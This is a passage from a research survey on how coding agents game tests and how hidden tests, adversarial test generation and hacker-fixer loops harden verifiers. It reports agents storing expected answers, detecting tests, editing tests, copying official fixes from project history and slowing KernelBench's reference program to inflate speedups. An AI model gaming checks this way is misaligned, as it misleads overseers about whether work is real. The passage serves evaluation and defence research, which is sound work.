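Merging is harder to protect than a benchmark because in most projects the tests sit in the same codebase as the program, and a legitimate change often has to update them. Rejecting every test edit would therefore block a lot of good work. A reasonable compromise is to run the old tests alongside the new ones and have a person review any change that weakens or removes an existing test.

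### Hidden tests and SpecBench

An agent that can't edit the tests may still be able to read them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) varied models' access to the tests on tasks that can't be passed without cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, which had been Claude Opus 4.1's main way of cheating. But models could still write code that detected a particular test and returned the expected result. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero.

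A held-out test is hidden from the agent and used only to judge its finished work. Smith and colleagues used a held-out suite to show that GenProg's patches overfit. SpecBench, by Zhao and colleagues, uses held-out tests to judge whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

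For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of a single feature. An average of 93 hidden tests combine those features as a real user would. The specification already requires these combinations, and the reference version passes both sets. The researchers then calculate:

- gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

One task is to build a database that can join two tables, group the rows, and keep only the groups that meet a condition, all in a single query. Agents often wrote separate code for each operation. In one such program, a query that joined employees to departments and then grouped the result failed because the grouping code couldn't find the columns that the join had added. The program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. This task has only 11 hidden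 tests, so each is worth about nine points.

The table adds three compilers, programs that translate source code into instructions a machine can run.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database with separate code for each operation | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Compiler with stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
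| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

The compiler with stored answers recognised the visible test programs and returned outputs the agent had prepared, without compiling anything. The agent had written a real compiler earlier in the run, but the search loop, AIDE, selected the fake one because it passed more visible tests.

A small gap is not necessarily a good sign, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Anyone who uses the gap should look at the hidden pass rate as well.

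### Larger programs, longer searches and richer tests

SpecBench's abstract reports that the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points for the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. At that rate, the gap would be about 50 points larger on the largest task than on the smallest. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any particular task. Some of the growth may also come from time pressure, because each step had a limit of 10 minutes (20 for compilers) whether the agent was building a small parser or an operating system kernel.

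Yet longer searches did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. In an earlier version of the study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The visible measure was the program's own speed, and the hidden one was the speed of a full training run that used it. The share of tasks that improved on the visible measure exceeded the share that improved on the hidden one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and 57.8 after 100. Some of this difference may be harmless, since a real speed-up in a small program can be too small to show in the full run.

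Adding visible tests of combined features had mixed results. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. (The 65-point gap above was for one database program.) The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. A gap can also shrink because the new visible tests are harder and lower the visible pass rate, which is another reason to watch the hidden pass rate.

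### Whether a gap means gaming

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, since a program that met the specification would pass both sets of tests. The label is fair in a broad sense, but it also suggests that the agent gamed the tests, which a gap alone can't show. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how reward hacking emerges in training, makes the same point about programs that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) also distinguishes SpecBench's gap from direct observation of stored answers or altered tests.

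Much of SpecBench's evidence points to a lack of ability. Deliberate exploits were rare, but features often failed to work together. Weaker models had larger gaps, even though all models did about equally well on the visible tests. The experiment with richer visible tests helps separate the causes. If an agent improves when it can see combined tests, it had the ability but lacked the feedback, which seems to be what happened with the database. The C compiler looks more like a task that was too hard.

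"Gaming" seems the wrong word for Claude's C Compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, and nobody optimised it for SpecBench. Its gap came almost entirely from accepting invalid programs. The large suite that guided its development checked only whether valid programs worked. This coverage gap is much like vinext's.

Reading the code gives a clearer answer than comparing scores. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three models speed up programs for graphics processors on 22 tasks, keeping each new version only if it scored better on the measured settings. Nobody asked the models to cheat. Of 53 improvements, 16 (30%) failed to carry over to a hidden setting, and Gallego examined each of these:

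- In 11, the code favoured the measured settings and left others slow or wrong.
- In three, the method suited the measured data but not data with a different pattern.
- In two, the hidden setting left no room for a speed-up.

So about two-thirds of these failures were a kind of gaming, though Gallego attributes it to the selection process, not to intent. The share in SpecBench is probably lower, because deliberate exploits were rare there.

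### StrongDM's scenarios

StrongDM, which makes software for managing access to computer systems, relies on something like held-out tests in place of human review. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team whose rules forbid people to write or review the code. The agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true". The team also saw that an agent could rewrite any test stored in the codebase.

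It therefore switched to scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish and are "often stored outside the codebase". A language model judges the results, partly because much of the software contains AI agents and may behave differently from one run to the next. The score, called satisfaction, is the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of outside services such as Slack and Jira so it could run thousands of scenarios an hour.

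Willison visited StrongDM's AI team in October 2025. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) likens the scenarios to testing by an outside quality team. Willison was surprised that anyone would build security software this way, and would find the approach less interesting if it really takes the recommended $1,000 a day in model fees for each engineer.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) is more critical. It argues that a model judging code may share the blind spots of the model that wrote it, that nobody knows who is liable for a fault in code no person has read, and that customers have no standard for deciding whether a satisfaction score is high enough. Osmani (2026) thinks such "software factories" should keep human review and direct it to where automated checks break down.

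The worry about shared blind spots seems the most serious. Hiding a scenario stops the agent from fitting its code to it, but doesn't help if the judge misunderstands the scenario in the same way as the agent. The imitation services could have a similar weakness, because Willison understood that agents built them largely from public documentation, which proved incomplete in vinext's case. McCarthy reports no defect rates, so it is hard to tell how well the process works. Storing scenarios outside the codebase protects them only if the agent can't read the place where they are stored.

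### How hidden tests wear out

Hidden tests can leak by accident. Gallego mistakenly described the hidden setting in three task descriptions. In four cases, models wrote code specifically for that setting, and all four passed the final check. When Gallego removed those details and reran the tasks, the special code disappeared.

Answers can also leak through a project's history. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a model that copied about a quarter of its correct SWE-bench answers from official fixes in the projects' histories. Gui found that models search for such fixes even when none exist, so it is safest to assume that an agent will find any fix left in the history.

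An agent may also be able to guess what a test contains. Some of Gallego's cryptography tasks used settings from short, standard lists, so a model could prepare for every possibility. Gallego recommends varying something that an agent can't list in advance, such as the statistical pattern of the data.

Repeated use wears out hidden tests even without a leak. Each reported result tells the agent a little about them, and the agent can keep whatever changes happened to score well. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a standard bound on how far this can go. Suppose the hidden suite has n tests, drawn at random from the uses that matter, and the agent has received k yes-or-no answers about its attempts. There are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. With 95% confidence, the final program's measured pass rate is then within this distance of its true one:

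√[ln(2 × 2ᵏ ÷ 0.05) ÷ 2n]

| Hidden tests | No earlier answers | After 20 answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | 30 points | 60 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 9 points | 19 points |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 3 points | 6 points |

These margins are for the worst case, and most searches should weaken the guarantee far less. But SpecBench averages 93 hidden tests, which puts it near the top row, where almost no guarantee remains after a hundred answers.

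Bertran and colleagues had Claude agents develop machine learning models on eight datasets and found that repeated scoring caused little overfitting. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did as well as those that saw full scores. Overfitting became common when agents could read the validation data and were told to maximise their score by any means. In that case, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Reading the data was evidently much more dangerous than receiving results. These datasets had thousands of validation examples, though, so agents could overfit to a suite of 100 tests sooner.

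In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposed up to eight changes to a machine learning program in each of 200 rounds, all evaluated on the same data. Under rules modelled on current self-improvement systems, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes brought no real improvement. This share fell to zero under a stricter rule, which required stronger evidence as the rounds went on and let the model see only which change was accepted, if any.

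The best of the looser rules ended with about the same accuracy as the strict one, so the false gains did little lasting harm here. In ordinary software, a false gain might be a security hole, and later improvements would not make up for it. It is also unclear how much feedback contributed to the false gains. Another rule, which corrected for the number of comparisons but not for feedback, also accepted no false gains, although it missed many real ones when the evaluation set was small. Luck in picking the best of many candidates may therefore explain most of the false gains.

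*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a simple version of these precautions. The system splits its test cases once, keeps the hidden ones away from every agent that proposes changes, and takes only their overall pass rate. On its largest suite, one round of optimisation raised the visible pass rate by 11.1 points and the hidden rate by 10.5. The paper treats this as good evidence that the improvement was general, but the hidden set had only 19 cases, so a rise of 10.5 points amounts to two cases. For suites of fewer than 20 cases, the system uses no hidden set.

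### What secrecy costs an honest agent

An honest agent also does worse when it can't see the tests. In ImpossibleBench, hiding them lowered the models' scores on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks, and read-only access restored most of the lost performance. A failed test shows a programmer where to look and can settle what a vague requirement means. If the shop had asked only for a 2% fee on "large" amounts, visible tests would show the agent where the fee starts. With hidden tests, the agent would have to guess, and a sensible solution could fail, as some valid fixes did on SWE-bench Verified. A team that hides its tests therefore needs to write its requirements more carefully.

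Test feedback helps models cheat as well as solve tasks. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and told them which tests had failed, the average pass rate on solvable tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the cheating rate on impossible ones rose from 33% to 38%. Letting models stop and report a faulty task was more useful, cutting cheating on impossible tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, with a fairly small loss on solvable tasks. It helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. Newer models may respond differently, but the option is easy to offer.

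SpecBench's division of tests also suggests a compromise: a team can let the agent run tests of individual features while it works, but hide the tests that combine them. If the agent needs to see a hidden test to find out why it failed, the team can reveal it, count it as visible from then on, and write a new hidden one. This takes continuing work, and an open-source project would have to keep part of its test suite private.

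## Generating tests that wrong solutions fail

Hidden tests protect only the behaviour they check, so a team still has to write tests for the gaps it finds. Researchers increasingly give that job to models, using a method called adversarial test generation. It starts from wrong solutions that pass the current suite and looks for tests that catch them:

1. Collect plausible wrong solutions. They can be agents' real submissions, deliberate exploits, or copies of the reference fix with errors added.
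2. Show a model the task, the reference fix and one wrong solution, and ask for a test that tells the two apart.
3. Run the test on both.
4. Keep the test only if the reference passes and the wrong solution fails.

The shop's billing function should charge 2% on amounts above 100, but the wrong version charges a flat 4 on those amounts. A model might propose four tests.

| Proposed test | Reference | Always 4 above 100 | Decision |
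|---|---|---|---|
| Fee on 50 is 0 | passes | passes | discard |
| Fee on 1,000 is 2 | fails | fails | discard |
| Fee on 1,000 is 20 | passes | fails | keep |
| Fee on 225.25 is 4.505 | passes | fails | keep |

The test at 50 doesn't distinguish the two versions, and the test that expects 2 has the wrong answer. The third test is the one the suite was missing. The last test is unfair because the requirement doesn't mention rounding. A correct program might charge 4.51, and the test would reject it only because the reference doesn't round. Step 4 shows only that one correct solution passes a test, so other correct solutions may still fail it.

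*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a safeguard against tests that depend on how the reference fix is written. The system rewrites the fix in ways that don't change its behaviour, such as renaming variables or restructuring a loop, and discards any test that a rewritten version fails. This would not remove the rounding test, because the rewritten fix still wouldn't round. For cases like that, the system relies on a model to judge whether a test checks the task or merely the reference.

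The wrong solutions are altered copies of the reference fix that still pass the official tests. On SWE-bench Verified, at least one was found for 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). The standard small changes used in mutation testing produced them on only 50 tasks, while GPT-5-mini produced them on 380. In a sample of 77 tasks, wrong solutions most often passed because the tests tried too few inputs (56%).

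One task required changing how the web framework Django encodes special characters. The reference fix updated both the encoding function and a second function, which has to decode those characters before it handles web addresses. An agent changed only the first function and passed, because the official test checked only that function's output. The new test ran text through both functions and caught the omission.

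The system kept 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks. The other 174 tasks with a surviving wrong version got none. Some of those versions may have been acceptable solutions, so 77% is probably an overestimate of the share of tasks with a real gap.

### Soundness and discrimination

A test suite is sound if correct solutions pass it, and discriminating if wrong solutions fail it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because an empty suite is sound and a suite that fails every solution is discriminating.

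Discrimination and soundness conflict because a solution has to pass every test. Adding a test may improve discrimination by rejecting more wrong solutions, but it can never improve soundness because it can't make a rejected solution pass. If each generated test independently has a 1% chance of wrongly rejecting a particular correct solution, a suite of 100 such tests will reject that solution with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

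Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both qualities in *SWEPATCHTEST*, using 619 tasks from three benchmarks. They collected 82,579 patches from coding agents, an average of about 45 correct and 89 wrong per task. Twelve agents then each wrote a test suite for every task, and the researchers ran each suite on all of that task's patches. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks where a suite failed on the original buggy code, passed with the reference fix, accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one.

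| Model | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every wrong patch rejected | Tasks with every correct patch accepted | Tasks with everything right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 47.7% | 28.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 34.9% | 30.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 32.5% | 31.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 49.4% | 22.9% | 6.0% |

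GPT-5.6 Sol did best overall, although its lead over the two Claude models is not statistically significant. Its suites caught most wrong patches but also rejected half of the correct ones, so they would block many correct changes if used as a merge gate.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieves both soundness and discrimination on 9.2% of tasks, below the 13.6% (47.7% × 28.6%) expected if the two were unrelated. The other three models also fall short of their expected rates. So suites strict enough to catch every wrong patch seem more likely than others to reject some correct patch.

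The 9.2% makes generated tests look worse than they would on everyday work. The researchers removed tasks where the bug was easy to reproduce, and a suite fails a task if it misjudges even one of roughly 133 patches. The labels are also imperfect, because a patch counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's official tests. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.6 Sol's suites accepted only 34.3% of the patches labeled correct, but some of the patches they rejected may have been wrong, since TestJack refuted 43.5% of passing solutions on the same benchmark.

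When generated tests disagree with the official ones, it can be hard to tell which are right. In one task, a web server had to accept a setting that listed several network addresses. The generated test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests don't require. The task description specified neither behavior. By the official labels, the generated suite accepted about a third of the wrong patches and rejected about half of the correct ones.

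### What stricter tests did to accepted patches

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. They ran the new tests on the reference fix and on patches that had passed the original tests. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the test and the patch to decide whether the original tests were too weak.

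In one task, a curve-fitting function in a plotting library had to handle missing data. The official test covered only data with values missing from both columns. An agent's patch removed the missing values from each column separately, then raised an error if the columns' lengths differed. A new test with a value missing from only one column exposed the fault.

UTBoost found 345 patches wrongly labelled as passing, 176 on Lite and 169 on Verified. Weak tests caused some of these errors, and a parser bug caused others. SWE-bench reads the results from the text that the tests print, and its parser misread entries that ran over more than one line. On Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong passes and a corrected parser exposed 79, with two patches in both groups. Better tests alone would therefore have missed 77 of the 169 mislabelled patches there.

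SWE-ABS, a later system from Yu and colleagues, used GPT-5. Its tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.78%), while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. Under SWE-ABS's tests, the top agent dropped from first place to fifth.

SWE-ABS builds its tests in three steps, and the researchers measured the result after each.

| Tests included | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average drop in score (points) |
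|---|---|---|
| Varied tests written from the task and the reference | 190 | 10.3 |
| Plus tests for relevant code that no test ran | 198 | 11.3 |
| Plus tests aimed at plausible wrong fixes | 251 | 14.6 |

About 70% of the total drop came from the first step, in which a strong model wrote more tests while able to see the reference. Tests aimed at wrong fixes added more to the drop than tests aimed at coverage, but a team could get much of the benefit without the adversarial steps.

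To find unfair tests, the system also generates altered fixes, has three models vote on whether each one behaves like the reference fix, and loosens any test that rejects an equivalent one. When the researchers read through the results, they still found tests tied to the reference fix on 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected them by hand. Those tasks account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections. Without those 501, the share of rejected patches would fall from 19.8% to 15.2%.

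Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. In one task, Django had to pass a database password to another program in a new way. The official test used a text password, while the SWE-ABS test used a number, and 25 patches failed because they didn't convert the number to text. The reference fix includes this conversion, and a careful engineer might well include it. But the task, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so some reviewers would call those 25 patches correct.

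The *Probe to Generate* tests cut the scores of ten leading agents on the same benchmark by 4.2% to 9.0%. TestJack, which rejects tests that require more than the task description does, refuted 7.6% of an ordinary agent's passing solutions. The studies used different agents and test writers, so we can't attribute the whole spread to their rules for what counts as a fair test, but those rules probably matter a good deal. All these studies found that some accepted patches were wrong, but their estimates of the share range from about one in a hundred to about one in five.

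Harder tasks don't seem to have stricter tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9%, SWE-ABS lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified.

### Training on adversarial tests

The systems above use general-purpose models to write tests. Other researchers have trained models specifically to write tests, or used adversarial tests to train models to write code. This work mostly uses short programming puzzles, where a test is just an input and its expected output.

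| Method | What the researchers train | Source of wrong solutions | What earns the reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATGen | a test writer | fresh attempts that pass the current test | a correct expected output, plus exposing the bug | valid, bug-exposing tests rose from 14.4% to 37.0% |
| Two-stage training | one model that writes code and tests | the model's own recent failures | for tests, soundness first, then soundness and exposing the bug together | puzzles solved at first attempt rose from 14.4% to 24.1% |
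| EvolveCoder | a code writer | 64 attempts by eight models | passing the evolved tests | average benchmark score rose from 44.8 to 49.0 |

The results measure different things, so they don't rank the methods.

In ATGen, Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGEN*, set a test writer against a supply of increasingly subtle bugs. They took puzzles from two public collections, APPS and Codeforces, and had GPT-4o-mini produce 16,822 faulty solutions for training. The test writer sees a puzzle and a faulty solution and proposes one test. It earns a reward if the reference solution gives the expected output, and a further reward if the faulty solution then fails. (A third part of the reward is for using the right format.)

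When a test catches its bug, GPT-4o-mini makes new attempts at the puzzle until one passes that test but fails the human-written suite, or until it reaches a limit. If it finds such an attempt, that becomes the new target. GPT-4o-mini tries to solve the puzzle normally because planted bugs might teach the test writer to spot only artificial mistakes.

Of the model's tests, 37.0% were valid and exposed the bug, compared with 16.2% for UTGen, an earlier system trained on fixed examples. The same model trained without the fresh, increasingly subtle bugs reached 34.0%, so reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain, and those bugs, the paper's main idea, added only three points.

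ATGen also shows the tension between soundness and discrimination within a single test. When the researchers rewarded inputs for breaking the faulty program even if the expected output was wrong, 62.6% of inputs broke it but only 44.7% of expected outputs were right. When they rewarded only complete success, 47.5% of inputs broke the program and 67.7% of expected outputs were right. About 30% of tests were usable either way. Inputs that break programs tend to be unusual cases, for which the right output is hard to work out.

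Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, handle this tension by teaching the model to write correct tests first. They used 6,318 puzzles from the TACO collection, each with a reference solution and a reliable test suite. In the first stage, a test gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution gives the expected output and the test isn't copied from the puzzle's examples, and 0 otherwise, so even trivial tests can get full marks. The second stage begins once about 75% of the model's tests are correct. From then on, a test gets a reward of 1 only if it meets the same conditions and a wrong program fails it.

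Starting with the second stage doesn't work for a weak model, because its answers almost never meet both conditions. The training method compares several answers to the same prompt and favours the better ones, so it can't improve the model when every answer scores 0.

The trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of the TACO validation puzzles on its first attempt, compared with 18.9% for a version trained on a fixed set of similar examples. When the trained model made 16 attempts at each puzzle, wrote one test for each attempt, and submitted the attempt that passed the most tests, its success rate rose to 35.4%. The same procedure raised the untrained model's rate only from 14.4% to 18.7%, so the trained model's tests were evidently much better at identifying good code.

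Xu and colleagues derive a bound on how often this kind of selection picks a wrong program. Let N be the number of programs, at least one of them correct, and K the number of independently generated tests. Let α be the share of tests whose expected output is wrong, and δ the share that are valid and catch a given wrong program, taking whichever wrong program is hardest to catch. If δ is greater than α, the chance of picking a wrong program is at most:

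(N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² ÷ 2)

With 16 programs, guaranteeing an error rate below 5% takes 72 tests when the margin δ − α is 0.4 and 286 when it is 0.2. The experiment used only 16 tests per puzzle, too few for the bound to guarantee anything at these margins, so its good results show that selection can work much better than the worst case.

The formula also shows why soundness matters more at a gate than in selection. In selection, an unsound test lowers a correct program's count by one, and enough good tests can make up for that. A gate requires every test to pass, so one unsound test can permanently block a correct change. A generator good enough for choosing between candidates may therefore be unfit for writing merge tests.

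Both ATGen and two-stage training need a reference solution for every problem. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relies instead on agreement between candidate solutions. It starts with problems from five public collections, and GPT-4.1-mini produces a harder version of each, with about 20 tests. Eight open models then make eight attempts each. In every round, the test writer sees how five of these attempts did and writes new tests. Some target cases that the strongest attempts miss, and others are meant to separate attempts that had looked alike.

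After three rounds, the average number of tests per problem had risen from 10.8 to 35.0, and the share of attempts that passed had fallen from 43.8% to 31.2%. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the fall alone doesn't prove the tests improved, since wrong tests would also make attempts fail.

The method's main protection against wrong tests is to drop any test that fewer than 10% of the attempts pass, which with 64 attempts means any test that six or fewer pass. This is a sensible way to remove nonsensical tests, but it also discards a correct test of a case that only six attempts handled correctly, which is the kind of test the method is meant to find. A wrong test can also survive if it encodes a common mistake.

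The best evidence that the evolved tests are good comes from using them as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter model. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 44.8 to 46.6 with the original tests and to 49.0 with the evolved ones. Ruan and colleagues don't guarantee that any particular test is correct. That may be acceptable in training, where a few wrong rewards among many have little effect, but such tests would be a poor basis for rejecting people's work.

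Lu and colleagues got a similar benefit from choosing training examples by how well the tests in them judged patches. With the largest set of examples, the share of tasks where their model's suites got everything right rose from 1.3% to only 3.9%. The model's bug-fixing score on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 67.5% to 71.8%.

### Whether a repaired test suite has really improved

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for eight of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that had confirmed exploits, aiming to block those exploits. A model judge then read each test and decided, by a vote of three answers, whether it would block the exploit. Rajan later ran the tests to see whether the judge was right.

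Most of the generated tests were broken. Of the 105 that gave a clear result on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. Rajan examined six failing tests that the judge had approved and found an ordinary bug in each, such as an incorrect import or an assertion that reversed the documented behaviour. A team that added these tests without running them on the reference fix would have made the tasks impossible to pass honestly.

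The judge was little help in finding the good ones. Across four versions of the experiment, it made 92 claims that a test blocked an exploit, and execution could settle 61 of them:

- 31 tests did block the exploit;
- 14 failed on the reference fix;
- 16 passed on both the reference and the exploit, so they blocked nothing.

Three of the four versions removed tests that failed on the reference before the judge saw them, which raised the judge's accuracy from 51% across all four versions to 62% in those three. The judge still couldn't reliably tell when a test missed its target. This error matters most for security, because a harmless test makes a repair look successful.

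Without the reference check, the judge's verdicts implied that seven of the eight tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one. With the check, the verdicts implied five and execution confirmed two, but this is not a fair test of the check. The program had loaded the wrong file, and 19 of the 20 exploits that the tests were supposed to block were not the confirmed ones. A second fault let a script apply only part of a patch and run the tests anyway. Neither fault produced an error message, and Rajan found both only by running the tests against the real exploits. An earlier version of the paper had reported nine of 11 tasks repaired.

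Rajan's later results are much better. Of 324 wrong fixes confirmed in SWE-smith's training data, 290 (89.5%) now have a test that the reference passes and the wrong fix fails. The biggest change is that a test counts only if running it confirms both outcomes, so a judge's confident mistakes can't inflate the total.

The work was probably easier as well. Each test had to catch one wrong fix, whereas a task in the first experiment counted as repaired only if the new tests blocked every confirmed exploit. SWE-smith's tasks also start from working code with a small error added, and the reference fix reverses that error, so the correct behaviour is clearer. Better models may have helped too. Rajan didn't test these explanations separately.

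The perfect repair rates in some of the other audits mean less. On SWE-bench Pro V2, for example, the rate had to be 100% because only exploits that failed a verified test were counted. For SWE-smith, model reviewers first judged the fixes wrong, and no generated test met both conditions for 34 of them.

A verified test is strong evidence that the suite now rejects one wrong fix. Because the check uses only one reference, the suite may still accept other wrong fixes or reject other correct ones. Running the new tests on a collection of other solutions, as Lu and colleagues did, would reveal more of both problems.

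Most new features have no reference to compare against. A team can still run generated tests on the existing program to protect behaviour that shouldn't change, but somebody has to confirm that each expected result for new behaviour follows from the requirement. This is often less work than reading the whole change. In the billing example, a person could have rejected the rounding test at a glance.

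## Alternating attack and repair

A new test blocks the exploit it targets and perhaps a few similar ones, but an attacker can look for another way past the repaired verifier. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) therefore repeat the attack after every repair in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*. BenchJack similarly alternates between attacking and patching, but the hacker-fixer loop adds a third model that checks whether honest solutions still pass.

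### The hacker, the fixer and the solver

Before the loop starts, the third model, called the solver, gets up to four attempts at the original task. If it fails them all, the researchers drop the task. Each round then has three steps:

1. The hacker tries to earn full marks without doing the work. It gets up to three attempts and can read what went wrong in the earlier ones.
2. The fixer studies the successful attack and edits a copy of the verifier to block it. It can't change the task's instructions. If it decides that the hacker solved the task honestly, it leaves the verifier alone.
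3. The solver attempts the task honestly against the edited copy. If it passes, the edits become permanent. If it fails, the loop discards them and the fixer tries again, with a record of the failure.

The loop stops when the hacker fails all three attempts in a round, or after ten rounds of attack.

In the billing example, the hacker might begin with the flat fee of 4, and the fixer would add a test at 1,000. The hacker might then store the three expected answers, and the fixer would switch to random amounts. If the fixer also required an exact match with the reference's unrounded fees, a solver that rounded to the nearest cent would fail, and the loop would discard that repair.

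The hacker shows the fixer where the weaknesses are, so the fixer doesn't have to guess. The solver keeps the fixer from bringing the attack success rate to zero by making the verifier reject everything.

The hacker can also read the verifier's code, although the agents that the verifier later grades cannot. This access helped on KernelBench, a benchmark where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. One hacker earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times by slowing down the reference program. In 49 attempts without access to the code, no hacker thought of this trick, though in principle they could have.

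### Sharing repairs between tasks

The KernelBench tasks in Zhong and colleagues' study all use the same grading code, so a weakness found on one task usually affects the others. The fixers therefore share a pool of repairs, to which they may add only general ones, such as a check that nobody has tampered with the timer. When new repairs appear in the pool, each task's fixer spends its next round installing them.

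By the end, the verifier for the first KernelBench task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own. The shared pool and access to the code both helped. Published exploits originally succeeded on this task 62% of the time. That rate fell to 52% after a loop with neither feature, 6% with only the shared pool, 2% with only access to the code, and 0% with both.

### When a reference solution replaced the solver

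These results came from a loop in which Gemini 3 Flash was both hacker and fixer. To test the repaired verifier, Zhong and colleagues had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, write 133 attacks based on descriptions of 15 published exploits, another 49 without hints, and 49 honest solutions. They ran the same submissions against each version of the verifier.

| Verifier | Attacks using known exploits that passed | Attacks without hints that passed | Honest solutions that passed |
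|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the loop and one further repair | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The middle row shows why the solver matters. To save time, the researchers checked each KernelBench repair against one fixed reference solution instead of a solver. The task instructions showed the standard method for adding custom graphics code, but the reference never used it. When the fixer blocked that method along with some exploits, the reference still passed, so the loop didn't detect that honest solutions now failed.

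In the eleventh round, one task's fixer did notice the problem. It tried its own honest solution, saw it fail, and narrowed the repair. The share of Gemini's honest solutions that passed then rose to 94%. But the fixers for other tasks had not made that correction, so the broad version was still in the shared pool, and within two rounds this task's fixer had copied it back.

For the last row, the researchers showed the fixer an honest solution that failed and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The paper's introduction says that the loop preserved honest solving on KernelBench, but this is true only after that extra step. The step could also make the verifier less secure. When the researchers relaxed the fifth-round verifier in the same way, the success rate of known exploits rose from 5% to 41%. By the eighth round, other repairs made up for the relaxation.

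The 0% attack rates were measured on a fixed set of attacks from a model that couldn't see the verifier or learn from failure. The loop's hacker was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, some of which were spent installing shared repairs.

### Smaller gains on Terminal Bench

On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, where Gemini 3 Flash also served as the solver, the success rate of attacks with known exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks without hints fell more, from 39.2% to 16.7%.

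The first drop was probably small because all eight known exploits tampered with the tools or environment that the verifier relied on, and the tests still ran in the same container as the agent. The most successful of the eight worked 73% of the time after the loop.

The honest solve rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%, even though the loop included a solver. The solver attempts each repaired task once, so it will usually miss a repair that blocks one honest approach in ten. In one task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the program's intermediate calculations with the reference's. The test stopped attackers from faking the result, but it also rejected solvers that had changed the calculation for good reasons.

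Repairing the tests can't fix every task. In one task, the agent must erase a file by overwriting it several times. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so a verifier running there can't detect whether the agent overwrote the file.

### Counting the hackable tasks

The same research group has measured how many tasks need such repairs. It told three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) to cheat on command-line tasks from five collections, without showing them the verifiers. The group published the exploits as Terminal Wrench. Its count of hackable tasks has changed twice.

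| Publication in 2026 | Hackable tasks | Hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Wrench*, April | 331 of 1,860 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June | 323 of 1,968 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October | 409 of 1,860 | 47 of 89 |

The October figures come from a follow-up by Zeng and colleagues, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*.

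The totals differ because some collections overlap, and the total of 1,968 includes 108 tasks twice. Without the duplicates, the June rate would be 17% instead of 16%, so most of the rise to 22% comes from an increase in the number of hackable tasks.

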